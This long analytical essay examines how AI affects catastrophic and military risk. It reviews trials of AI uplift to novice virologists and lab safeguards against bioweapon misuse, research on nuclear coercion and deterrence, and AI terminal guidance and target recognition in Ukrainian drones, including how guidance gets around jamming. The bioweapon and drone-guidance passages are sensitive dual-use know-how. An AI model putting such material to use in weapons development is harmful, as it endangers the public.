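The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists. But five beginners in the internet group completed the core tasks in eight weeks without AI or a teacher, which suggests that the difficulty of laboratory work is a weaker safeguard than some people assume. These beginners had advantages that a terrorist might lack, including a professional laboratory, free supplies and no need to hide.

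*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also compared beginners with and without AI, but on written questions and programming problems. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the average score rose from about 5 percent to 28 percent. So AI helped beginners answer hard questions, even though the laboratory trial found no clear improvement in what beginners could finish by hand.

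Tacit knowledge may not fully explain the difference. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks from the 2025 trial for one task that required some planning on a computer before the work by hand. The original results suggested that 56 people had planned correctly and only 12 of them had then succeeded, a rate of 21 percent. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could work. If all 12 successes came from these 29, the success rate for the work by hand was 41 percent. Many of the others had failed after the AI gave them wrong advice.

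Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so the researchers think a new trial could find more uplift. This is reasonable, but if the 41 percent success rate held, more than half of the participants would still fail in the lab even with better planning advice. The people who planned well may also have been more careful workers, in which case the others would have succeeded less than 41 percent of the time even with good advice.

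### How much protection laboratory skill gives

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They write for SecureBio, which works to prevent engineered pandemics. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic hands-on techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, but needs years to learn to diagnose failures that no manual describes. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, so many people already have the basic skills.

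Their argument depends on the claim that the easiest route to serious harm needs only those basic skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's cases suggest otherwise, since even state programmes with trained staff struggled. They differ partly because she studied whole weapons programmes, which had to produce agents in quantity and deliver them reliably, while Jia and her colleagues are concerned with someone who needs to make only a small amount of something that spreads. Fearon similarly says that production and delivery have been major obstacles for terrorists, but that a highly contagious agent might avoid them. A recent review he quotes found that experts "remain divided" on whether AI could help anyone design such an agent.

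The trials of beginners may also have tested the wrong people. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the company blocked these users. The cases do not prove that anyone intended to build a weapon, because the same research can have a peaceful purpose. But trained scientists, like Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, already have much of the skill that the beginners lacked. AI could give such people expertise in a neighbouring field, and a trial with undergraduates cannot measure how much that would help.

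AI companies have treated the risk as serious since 2025. In May of that year, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make biological weapons. In a controlled trial on planning how to acquire such weapons, people using the model scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet, but Anthropic had not established that the model was capable enough to require the stricter protections. In July, OpenAI also took a precaution, placing its ChatGPT agent in the "High" category for biological risk, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a beginner cause severe harm. Both companies now sell much more capable models.

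These safeguards are largely voluntary. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stresses that no law required Anthropic to block the five cases it found. Brundage adds that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if competitors relax theirs. Competition for the lead in AI could therefore make biological attacks easier, even if no competitor wants that.

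### What AI may do for defence

Defenders have usually been at a disadvantage. Koblentz wrote in 2004 that turning a pathogen into a weapon took two or three years, while developing a vaccine took eight to ten years and cost $300 million to $400 million. Most vaccines and tests work against only one disease, so a defender also has to guess which one an attacker will choose.

COVID-19 showed that vaccine development can be much faster. The American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators authorised it that December. AI could have saved little time on the design, because nearly all of the delay came from clinical trials, manufacturing and then distribution. AI might shorten some of these stages, for instance by finding better production methods, but researchers running a trial would still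 have to wait to see whether participants fall ill.

This is the same gap between knowledge and physical work that held back the beginners in the laboratory. It slows defenders as well as attackers, but defenders have far more physical work to do, because a government has to protect millions of people while an attacker might need to succeed only once, in a single room. However, governments and drug companies have factories and trained staff, and can use the most capable AI openly.

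Some defences do not depend on knowing the disease in advance. Koblentz recommends air filters in buildings, which remove many kinds of airborne particles and can run all the time. AI might help more with early warning, by spotting unusual patterns in hospital records or test results. An incubation period of several days gives doctors time to treat people before they become seriously ill, but only if someone notices the attack soon enough.

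AI could also help investigators trace the source of an outbreak. That would make governments easier to deter and reduce the danger that one state attacks another for something a third party did. It would do little to deter a person who expected to die in the attack, so governments would still have to deny such people the means and limit the damage.

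## What nuclear weapons have changed in wars and disputes

Nuclear weapons have decided at most one modern war, and biological weapons have decided none. Since August 1945, the influence of nuclear weapons has come from the fear that someone might use them again. Researchers have looked for that influence in hundreds of disputes and still disagree about how large it is. Their disagreement matters for comparisons with AI because people who predict that AI will have a greater effect than nuclear weapons often assume that nuclear weapons changed almost everything.

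### The surrender of Japan

By the summer of 1945 Japan had lost most of its navy, and American bombers had burned dozens of its cities. In late July the Allies demanded unconditional surrender. An atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August, killing at least 70,000 people in the initial blast, and President Truman warned that more would follow. On 9 August the Soviet Union invaded Japanese-held Manchuria and a second bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki. Japan surrendered on 15 August.

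The bombs and the Soviet invasion came within three days of each other, so historians cannot easily separate their effects. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives more weight to the Soviet attack, which ended Japan's hope that Moscow would help it negotiate better terms. Richard Frank gives more weight to the bombs. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, note that most of the Japanese cabinet understood within a day of Hiroshima that other cities could be next. The cabinet still could not agree to surrender until Emperor Hirohito intervened. Downes and Glaser conclude that the bombs played at least a significant role, but that it may be impossible to know what moved the emperor most. Hirohito told the public about a "new and most cruel bomb", but his message to the armed forces two days later mentioned the Soviet attack and not the bomb.

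Japan was already losing the war when the United States dropped two atomic bombs on it in August 1945. The bombs may have brought its surrender forward by weeks or months, sparing both sides an invasion and helping keep Soviet troops out of Japan's main islands. That is a large effect on how the war ended, but much smaller than saving a losing side from defeat.

### The American monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. That monopoly is the closest historical parallel to only one state having superintelligence.

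The American nuclear monopoly gave Washington little control over Soviet behaviour. Moscow installed communist governments across Eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and blockaded West Berlin that June. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain to hint at a nuclear threat, though the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. The Soviet Union lifted the blockade after eleven months, by which time it was clear that Western aircraft could keep the city supplied.

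One reason is that the American arsenal was tiny. It held about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and crews needed days to assemble each one. Even if every bomb had hit its target, the Soviet army might still have overrun Western Europe. A state with a short lead in AI could also have too few new weapons to use its lead before that lead ended.

The monopoly probably helped more with defence. The United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million and still promised to protect Western Europe. Stalin also avoided shooting down the aircraft supplying Berlin. But the Soviet Union had just lost some 27 million people, so Stalin had good reasons to avoid another war whatever weapons the Americans had.

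### Whether nuclear weapons help states get their way

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for forcing an opponent to change its behavior. A nuclear weapon can destroy a disputed city but cannot capture it. A government that used one over anything less than its own survival would also suffer severe diplomatic consequences, so its opponents do not expect it to do so.

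Sechser and Fuhrmann tested this argument more fully in *Standoffs* (2017), a chapter of their later book. Their data cover 210 occasions between 1918 and 2001 when one state demanded a change from another and threatened force. They counted a threat as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for other challengers. Having nuclear weapons when the target had none did not help either. After they allowed for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, nuclear weapons made no statistically detectable difference.

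The failures include some very unequal disputes. American threats did not make North Korea release the crew of the *Pueblo*, a spy ship it had seized in 1968, or make Iran free the American embassy hostages in 1979.

Other researchers reached the opposite conclusion. *Winning with the Bomb* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) found that in international crises from 1945 to 2000, nuclear-armed states were more likely to prevail over opponents without nuclear weapons, and that these crises were shorter. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) found that in crises where both sides had nuclear weapons, the side with more of them tended to win. Kroenig reasons that the side that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a greater risk of one.

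Part of the disagreement is about what counts as winning. Both these studies rely on a database of crises that records whether a state got what it wanted, even if it had to fight for it. The database counts the 1991 Gulf War as an American victory, but Sechser and Fuhrmann count the American threat as a failure because Iraq refused to leave Kuwait until the coalition drove it out. The database also counts a 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo, in which American planes carried Belgian rescuers, as an American victory over the Soviet Union, though the Soviet Union only denounced the operation.

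Kroenig (2013) replied on an academic blog that the data on threats also had problems. In some versions of Sechser and Fuhrmann's analysis, states with weaker armies were more likely to get their way, which he took as a sign of faulty coding. He may be right, but the result could also arise because weak states make threats only when they are fairly sure of success.

Kroenig's result depends on very few cases. *Survivability not Superiority* (Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, 2013) points out that his 52 observations are 26 pairs of states, each counted once from either side. It also identifies a coding error that made the result look more certain than it was. After correcting the error and allowing for the small sample, the paper finds that a result this strong would appear about 7 times in 100 even if superiority made no difference, compared with about 3 times in 1,000 in Kroenig's original analysis.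 Leaving out any one of certain crises weakens the result further. The paper finds a more consistent link between winning and having a second-strike capability, but warns against firm conclusions from so little data.

### The disputes that never reach the records

A larger problem is that researchers see only the disputes that become serious enough to record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear-armed state and a state without nuclear weapons each have 100 disputes. The nuclear state's opponents give way quietly in 60 disputes, and it makes threats in the other 40 and wins 10. The non-nuclear state's opponents give way quietly in only 10, and it makes threats in the other 90 and wins 20. The nuclear state therefore gets its way 70 times and the other state 30 times. But researchers who saw only the threats would find success rates of 25 and 22 percent, and nuclear weapons would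 seem to make little difference.

In *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (Good Authority, 2014), Kroenig and two colleagues use Sechser's data and agree that nuclear and non-nuclear states have had about the same success rate with threats since 1945. Nuclear states succeeded in 10 of 49 threats, and other states in 16 of 69. But nuclear states made threats more often, about once in every 1,000 opportunities, compared with about once in 16,000 for other states. No nuclear-armed state in the data threatened an opponent that had more nuclear weapons.

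This pattern does not show that nuclear weapons caused the threats. The United States and the Soviet Union had worldwide interests and huge conventional forces, and would have made many threats anyway. Discussing Sechser and Fuhrmann's book in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, Beardsley argues that ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which can bias any comparison with other states. Six of the 49 threats came from South Africa, which kept its small arsenal secret until 1993, so its neighbours are unlikely to have given the weapons much thought.

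*The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* (Fanlo and Sukin, 2023) offers a way to reconcile some of these findings. It found that a larger arsenal is associated with victory only when the two arsenals are fairly close in size. A state with far fewer weapons will usually give in before a crisis starts, unless giving in would threaten its existence. The weaker states that do enter a crisis are therefore those willing to run grave risks.

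### Ten nuclear threats

Downes and Glaser think most of this literature tests the wrong thing, because only 6 percent of Beardsley and Asal's cases and 17 percent of Kroenig's involve a nuclear threat meant to make an opponent change course. In their own search, Downes and Glaser found only ten such threats since 1945.

| Year | Who threatened whom | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States, Japan | Surrender | Japan surrendered |
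| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal area | They left, mainly because of American economic pressure |
| 1958 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | They stayed |
| 1961 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | They stayed |
| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | The missiles left, in return for American concessions |
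| 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Resume border talks | China refused |
| 1969 | Soviet Union, China (second threat) | Resume border talks | China agreed |
| 1969 | United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | The war continued |
| 1973 | United States, Egypt | Drop a request for American and Soviet troops | Egypt dropped it, probably for other reasons |
| 2001–02 | India, Pakistan | Stop supporting militants | Pakistan made small, brief concessions |

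Downes and Glaser count three of the ten cases as successes: Japan, Cuba and the second threat to China. That rate is similar to the one in *Standoffs*, where more than 30 percent of all compellent threats succeeded, but ten cases are far too few for a useful comparison.

The Chinese case illustrates how little a successful threat may gain. In March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island and killed about 30 men. Moscow wanted talks about the border, but Beijing ignored it. In June Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites, without effect. In August Soviet diplomats asked the United States and other governments how they would react to a real attack on those sites. After the CIA director leaked the inquiry, Chinese leaders feared an imminent strike and agreed to talks, but they made no concessions in them.

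The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba because he expected an American invasion that would lead to nuclear war. President Kennedy had the same fear, so he promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Nuclear threats can also fail because they are unconvincing or unclear. In 1969 President Nixon put nuclear forces on alert to get Moscow to press North Vietnam for a settlement. To hide the alert from the American public, he kept it so small that it looked like a bluff, and Soviet leaders could not tell what he wanted from them.

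*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser 2026) distinguishes nuclear threats that the target could anticipate from those that surprised it. A state that enters a crisis expecting a nuclear threat has already decided that it can bear the risk. Japan could not make that decision because it did not know the bomb existed. A weapon secretly developed with AI might have the same advantage of surprise, but its target might not believe the threat until the weapon was used, since Japan believed in the bomb only because one had destroyed a city.

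### Whether nuclear weapons prevent wars

Nuclear weapons are thought to be most effective as a deterrent. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) found that war is much less likely when two states both have nuclear weapons, but more likely when only one of them does. He also found support for the "stability-instability paradox", the idea that states that feel safe from nuclear war take more risks in small conflicts.

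*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2013) reports that an earlier study implied two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war with each other. If an ordinary pair of rivals had a 1 in 1,000 chance of war each year, a nuclear pair would fight about once every 2.7 billion years. But India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil mountains of Kashmir the year after their 1998 nuclear tests, and more than 1,000 people probably died. When Bell and Miller tried to reproduce the study, they found that a computational error had exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million.

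Using better methods, Bell and Miller found no statistically significant difference in the risk of war when they compared pairs of nuclear-armed states with other pairs. They point out that most nuclear-armed states are far apart and that war between great powers is very destructive even without nuclear weapons. They also found little evidence for the paradox once they accounted for how often each pair had fought before. But so few pairs of states have nuclear weapons that this kind of test could easily miss a real effect. Bell and Miller also allow that nuclear weapons may prevent wars of conquest.

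The evidence on smaller conflicts is mixed. Bell and Miller found that nuclear-armed states got into more low-level conflicts with states that had no nuclear weapons, apparently because their interests expanded. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) reanalysed their data and found that this result was not robust, but that other states were less likely to start a military dispute with a nuclear-armed one. Using another method, Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, found that nuclear-armed states had about as many crises as otherwise expected, but that their opponents were similarly more reluctant to use violence. Having more nuclear weapons than a nuclear-armed rival seems to add little deterrence, since *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* found that it did not make the rival less likely to start a crisis.

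By contrast, *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) supports the paradox. In its mathematical model, conventional war becomes much less likely when either side has a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons. If the model is right, a technology that endangered nuclear arsenals could make conventional wars rarer but nuclear war more likely.

In his 1988 article *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist John Mueller argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would probably have kept the peace without nuclear weapons. Both had emerged from the Second World War as the leading powers, were fairly content with the result, and remembered how destructive the war had been. Soviet leaders hoped to spread communism through revolution and subversion rather than by invading Western Europe, and they knew how many tanks and aircraft American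 industry could produce. Mueller compared nuclear war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and another world war to jumping from the fifth floor. The higher jump is more frightening, but someone who is reasonably happy with life will not try either.

Mueller's argument is a useful corrective, but memories of the First World War did not prevent the Second. Leaders who start a conventional war can also hope to win it quickly and with few losses, as Hitler did in 1940, but they could not plausibly hope for that against a rival able to destroy their cities within hours. Mueller is more convincing about the American and Soviet governments of 1950 than about an aggressive leader who is willing to gamble.

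Deterrence could be much less reliable than its record since 1945 suggests. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year, the world would still have had about a 44 percent chance of avoiding one for those 81 years.

### Russia's threats over Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Putin warned that any country that interfered would face consequences it had never seen. Three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert. NATO governments refused to send troops or enforce a no-fly zone, and President Biden said that fighting Russia directly would mean a third world war. In 1991 the United States had led a coalition to free Kuwait from Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons. Western governments might have stayed out of a war with a non-nuclear Russia too, but they could have reversed that decision much more easily.

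Russia's threats did not stop Western aid to Ukraine. The United States and its allies sent tens of billions of dollars' worth of weapons, including rocket artillery in 2022, modern tanks in 2023 and F-16 fighters in 2024. Russian officials repeatedly warned of escalation, but Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in response.

Fear of escalation did slow some American aid to Ukraine. The United States sent rocket launchers in June 2022 without the longest-range missiles they could fire. It delivered long-range versions only in 2024, and let Ukraine use them against targets inside Russia that November. By then Russia had moved many aircraft out of their range. Russia then lowered its declared threshold for nuclear use and fired a new missile with non-nuclear warheads at the city of Dnipro. American officials also worried about their own limited missile stocks, so nuclear threats explain only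 part of the delay.

The danger seemed greatest in the autumn of 2022, when Russian forces were retreating. The journalist Bob Woodward has reported that American intelligence put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50 percent if Ukraine surrounded the Russian troops in Kherson. The troops withdrew across the river in November, giving up the only regional capital Russia had captured since the invasion, in a province it claimed to have annexed. Downes and Glaser think the risk grew because the war had gone badly for Russia, since few people had expected nuclear weapons to matter if Russia won quickly.

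Ukraine also seized part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and Russia took months to drive the Ukrainian troops out with conventional forces. Having nuclear weapons does not protect all of a country's territory from invasion. But Ukraine did not try to advance on Moscow, and its Western suppliers would probably have stopped it if it had.

Nuclear deterrence restrained Russia as well. Most of the weapons reached Ukraine through Poland and other NATO countries. Russia bombed depots in Ukraine but did not openly attack the ones across the border.

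Western leaders may respond more strongly to clearer threats. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) presented British members of parliament and members of the public with an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia. Respondents found explicit nuclear threats more believable than vague ones, and explicit threats made them more willing to give in. Some evidence, though not consistent across the samples, suggested that a threat had more effect if an automated system would launch the weapons. However, respondents faced no consequences for their answers, and a real government would also have to consider what its allies would think if it gave in.

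### India and Pakistan in May 2025

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck what it called militant bases in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft, and both sides then used missiles and drones. On 10 May India struck Pakistani air bases, including one near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. A ceasefire began that day.

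The Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026) describes this conflict as one of many between India and Pakistan. The two countries fought three wars before they became declared nuclear powers, and the one in 1971 split Pakistan in two when Bangladesh became independent. Since 1998 they have had the Kargil conflict and five military crises, but no war on that scale. The paper attributes this partly to nuclear deterrence. In *Restraining Kargil*, Gerchicoff (2013) considers deterrence the best explanation for why the 1999 Kargil fighting stayed limited. India kept its forces on its own side of the line dividing Kashmir, although crossing it would have made their task easier.

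India has since become bolder. It raided across the Line of Control in 2016, bombed a site in Pakistan proper in 2019, and hit air bases deep inside the country in 2025. *Threading the Needle* (2025) explains why such operations rarely win much. The attacker has to limit its operations to keep the other side from escalating, which makes military success harder. A defender can make it harder still by threatening to use nuclear weapons early, as Pakistan does.

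Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons in 2025. Indian officers denied hitting a suspected nuclear storage site, and an air base can serve both nuclear and conventional missions. Even so, a strike that India meant to be limited could have looked to Pakistan like the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear weapons. Deterrence did not prevent the fighting, but it may have helped to end it after four days, along with American pressure and both governments' ability to claim success.

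### Iran and North Korea

Iran has no nuclear weapons, but it has repeatedly attacked states that do. In January 2020, after the United States killed an Iranian general, Iran fired missiles at an American base in Iraq, injuring more than 100 soldiers. In October 2024 it fired about 200 ballistic missiles at Israel. During the war of June 2025 it fired more than 500 at Israel, killing about 30 people, and a smaller number at an American base in Qatar. It attacked Israel and American forces again in 2026.

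Nuclear weapons have been much less useful against limited attacks than against invasion. They did not stop Egypt and Syria from attacking Israeli-held territory in 1973, or Argentina from seizing the British-ruled Falkland Islands in 1982. In 2025 and 2026, Iran was already under attack and was not trying to conquer anyone. Israel and the United States could also hurt it badly with ordinary weapons, so nuclear retaliation was unnecessary and the threat of it was hard to believe.

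Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States joined by bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Both countries attacked Iran again in 2026. North Korea is at least as hostile to the United States, but it has nuclear weapons and nobody has bombed it. Many people conclude that Iran's mistake was to stop short of building a bomb.

North Korea's alliance with China and its ability to devastate Seoul discouraged an American attack long before it had nuclear weapons. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American spy plane and killed all 31 people on board, and Nixon decided against a military response. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, which could produce plutonium for weapons. Officials expected a war to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties and negotiated instead.

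Iran's protection was less secure. It relied largely on its missiles and on allied armed groups, above all Hezbollah in Lebanon, to deter an attack, and no great power was committed to fighting for it. During 2024 Israel severely weakened Hezbollah and damaged Iran's air defences, and in December Iran's ally Bashar al-Assad fell from power in Syria. These losses help to explain why the attack came in 2025 and not ten years earlier, since Iran had no nuclear weapons at either time.

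The nuclear programme was a main reason for the attack. Israel had already destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, before either country had a weapon. No state has yet launched an open campaign to destroy another's existing nuclear arsenal. Until it succeeds, a country trying to get nuclear weapons may therefore be in more danger than one that never tries.

If Iran had had a dozen nuclear missiles that could survive an attack, Israel and the United States would probably not have dared to bomb it so heavily. The United States would probably have hesitated to attack even a North Korea without nuclear weapons, because of the risk to Seoul and the risk of Chinese intervention. Iran's lack of a bomb therefore does more to explain why it was attacked than North Korea's arsenal does to explain why it has not been. Since 2017, when it tested missiles able to reach the American mainland,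 North Korea has also had protection that does not depend on China.

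## What AI has changed in the war in Ukraine

Drones now cause most casualties in the war in Ukraine, but people still fly most of the drones. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone wears goggles that show live video from the drone, and steers it into the target. Figures about what drones have done in Ukraine are therefore weak evidence of what AI has done there.

### How many drones use AI

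*Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, attributes about 80 percent of battlefield casualties and 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to drones. Shekhovtsov's *Russia’s War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing* (August 2026) attributes 70 to 80 percent of casualties on both sides to them. In September 2026, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said drones made over 95 percent of strikes, according to Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026). These figures can all be roughly right, because not every strike hurts someone. But much of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and soldiers, and Ukraine wants its allies to pay for more drones.

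Molloy reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and that more than 500 made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. The Ukrainian army used over 200,000 a month that year. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* cites President Putin's figure of 1.5 million drones made in Russia in the year to April 2025.

Few of these drones had AI guidance at first. Kateryna Bondar's CSIS paper *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says the army began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built that year. Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, estimated that the army wanted AI guidance in at least half the drones it bought in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

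The share of drones using AI guidance probably fell well short of expectations. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone developer with Ukraine's National Guard said in April 2026 that both sides had the technology but that it was "not widely employed". One Ukrainian company, NORDA Dynamics, has delivered more than 50,000 guidance modules, only enough for about a week of Ukraine's drone use. By October 2026 dozens of military units were flying an AI-guided drone from another company, The Fourth Law, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). The share is clearly rising, but no reliable public figure exists for 2026.

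### How terminal guidance works

The most important use of AI on board drones is terminal guidance, which steers the drone during the last stretch of its flight. Drones need it mainly because of jammers, which broadcast noise on the frequencies that link the pilot to the drone. Russian troops carry portable jammers that protect a tank or gun out to about 200 or 300 metres, so a pilot often loses contact with the drone just before it hits. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends.

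CSIS describes how two widely used systems get around this:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it comes out on the other side.
2. The pilot finds a target on the video and flips a switch while the drone is still outside the target's own jamming.
3. Software marks the target with a box. One algorithm follows the target from frame to frame, and another flies the drone towards it.
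4. The drone loses the pilot's signal and keeps going.

The Fourth Law's drone uses terminal guidance for about the last 500 metres of its flight. The guidance module is a camera and a small computer that together cost $50 to $100. The main limitation is accuracy, because a drone with terminal guidance will usually hit a tank somewhere but may miss the thin armour that a good pilot would aim for.

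Armies also have a simpler answer to jamming. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a hair-thin cable as it flies, and the pilot steers through the cable, so there is no radio signal to jam. Fibre-optic drones made up 70 percent of those the National Guard used by September 2026, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag. Even so, it has solved much of the problem that terminal guidance was meant to solve, and it seems to have spread faster, at least in the National Guard.

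### What a higher hit rate is worth

According to CSIS, terminal guidance raises the hit rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, so a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures, the most widely quoted about AI in the war, come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and with companies, some of which sell the guidance. Several interviewees agreed on them, but agreement among people with similar interests is much weaker evidence than a trial.

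There are other reasons for caution. Skilled pilots already hit 30 to 50 percent of the time without AI. Units may also save their guided drones for large targets in the open, which would make the guidance look better than it is. And manufacturers have sometimes claimed more than their drones achieved at the front. They told CSIS that one system could hit vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h, but months later Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025) said in its headline that the drones could not yet hit moving trucks.

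To see how much these hit rates matter, suppose an FPV drone costs $400 and guidance adds $100. *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) gives the $400 price for one model. If each attempt has the same chance of success, the average number of drones per hit is one divided by the hit rate.

| Drone and pilot | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
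| Unguided, average pilot | 15% | 6.7 | $2,667 |
| Unguided, skilled pilot | 40% | 2.5 | $1,000 |
| Guided, at the reported rate | 75% | 1.3 | $667 |
| Guided, if the reports are too optimistic | 40% | 2.5 | $1,250 |

At the hit rate its makers report, the guidance module cuts the cost per hit by three quarters compared with an average pilot and by a third compared with a skilled one. Even if that rate is too high, the module is so cheap that it would pay for itself if it raised an average pilot's hit rate only from 15 to 19 percent.

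Guided drones probably help more by hitting targets that are only briefly in range than by saving money. If a truck is in range only long enough for two attempts, an average pilot would hit it 28 percent of the time, and a pilot with guided drones 94 percent of the time. Soldiers can also learn to use the guidance in half an hour to a day, which matters to an army that keeps losing experienced pilots.

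The effect on the whole war depends on what share of drones have the guidance. At the rates above, guiding one drone in 200, as in 2024, would increase total hits by about 2 percent. Guiding half of all drones would triple total hits.

### Recognising targets

Terminal guidance follows a target that a person has chosen, while target recognition software finds possible targets itself and leaves the pilot to decide whether to attack. It does this by comparing the camera's images with thousands of labelled images of tanks, guns and trucks. CSIS reports that the software's range has grown from about 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions.

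The software is less reliable than these ranges suggest. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press in April 2026 that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that pilots could see, even though developers had trained the AI on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. A distant vehicle may fill only a few pixels, and good thermal cameras are expensive to put on a drone that flies only once. After Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers in June 2025, the Russians also repainted aircraft and put tyres on them to confuse recognition software. The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company with a commercial interest in the technology, said its model identified Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty and would soon match the best pilots.

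A fully autonomous drone would find, choose and attack a target without human involvement. McAuliffe (2026) reports in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that no army was routinely fielding such drones by September 2026, but thinks hundreds or thousands could be fighting within a few years. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a still unconfirmed report of what may have been an early test, in which Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024 after their operators switched them to a "Terminator mode". President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

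### Combining reports into one picture

Ukraine also uses AI behind the front, in battle-management software that combines reports from many sources. Its main system, Delta, receives sightings from drones, satellites and ground sensors. One AI tool, Zvook, detects aircraft and missiles by sound, and another, Griselda, searches group chats and intercepted Russian messages for useful details. The results appear on a shared map, where officers can check a sighting and send a drone or an artillery battery to attack it.

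The American company Palantir sells Ukraine software for similar work. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) explains that information used to be spread across dozens of systems that could not easily share it, so commanders might wait hours or days before acting. Faster sharing helps artillery crews and ordinary drone pilots as well as units with AI-guided drones, so it may have affected more strikes than terminal guidance has. But nobody has published before-and-after figures to test this, and much of Delta's value comes from a good shared map, which does not require AI. Palantir benefits too. Fedorov said that partners can train their models on data from a real war, and The Insider calls Ukraine the company's largest testing ground.

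Delta also differs from the AI targeting systems that Israel and the United States have used in air campaigns, because it mainly helps troops track and attack an army in front of them.

### Interceptor drones

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities and power stations with long-range drones, often hundreds in a night. Shooting them down with large air-defence missiles is expensive, so Ukraine has built small drones that chase and destroy them. Radar or microphones detect the attacker, a crew launches an interceptor, and an operator steers it close. On some models, software then locks on to the attacker and flies the rest of the way. This helps because the two aircraft may approach each other so fast that a short delay in the video link causes a miss. AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) mentions the AS3, an American-made interceptor with AI that Ukrainian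 troops also use.

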